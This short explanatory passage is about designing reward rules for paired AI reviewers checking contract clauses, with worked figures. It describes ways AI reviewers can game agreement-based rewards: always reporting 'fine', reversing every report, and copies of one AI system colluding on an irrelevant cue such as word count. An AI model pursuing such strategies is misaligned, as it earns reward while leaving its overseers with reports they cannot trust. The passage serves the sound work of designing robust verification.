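Rewarding agreement alone doesn't work. Suppose two AI reviewers are asked to check contract clauses, 90% of which are fine. If both report "fine" every time without reading anything, they always agree and get the full reward.

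The verifier can correct for this by subtracting the rate at which the reviewers' reports match when they review *different* clauses. Two accurate, honest reviewers always agree on the same clause, and their reports on two randomly chosen clauses match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so they earn $1 - 0.82 = 0.18$. Two reviewers that always say "fine" earn $1 - 1 = 0$.

But two other strategies still earn at least as much as telling the truth. If both reviewers reverse every report, they also earn 0.18. If both say "fine" whenever a clause has an even number of words, and half of the clauses do, they earn $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, nearly three times as much.

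Zhao and colleagues criticise a more recent rule under which even a single verifier that reverses all its reports gets the highest possible payment. Their own scheme, which uses planted errors, makes such reversals unprofitable if the other verifiers are honest, and it can withstand limited collusion.

This guarantee doesn't cover a group in which every verifier follows the same misleading cue. Human verifiers would usually have to agree on the cue beforehand, but two copies of one AI system might react to the same irrelevant feature without communicating.
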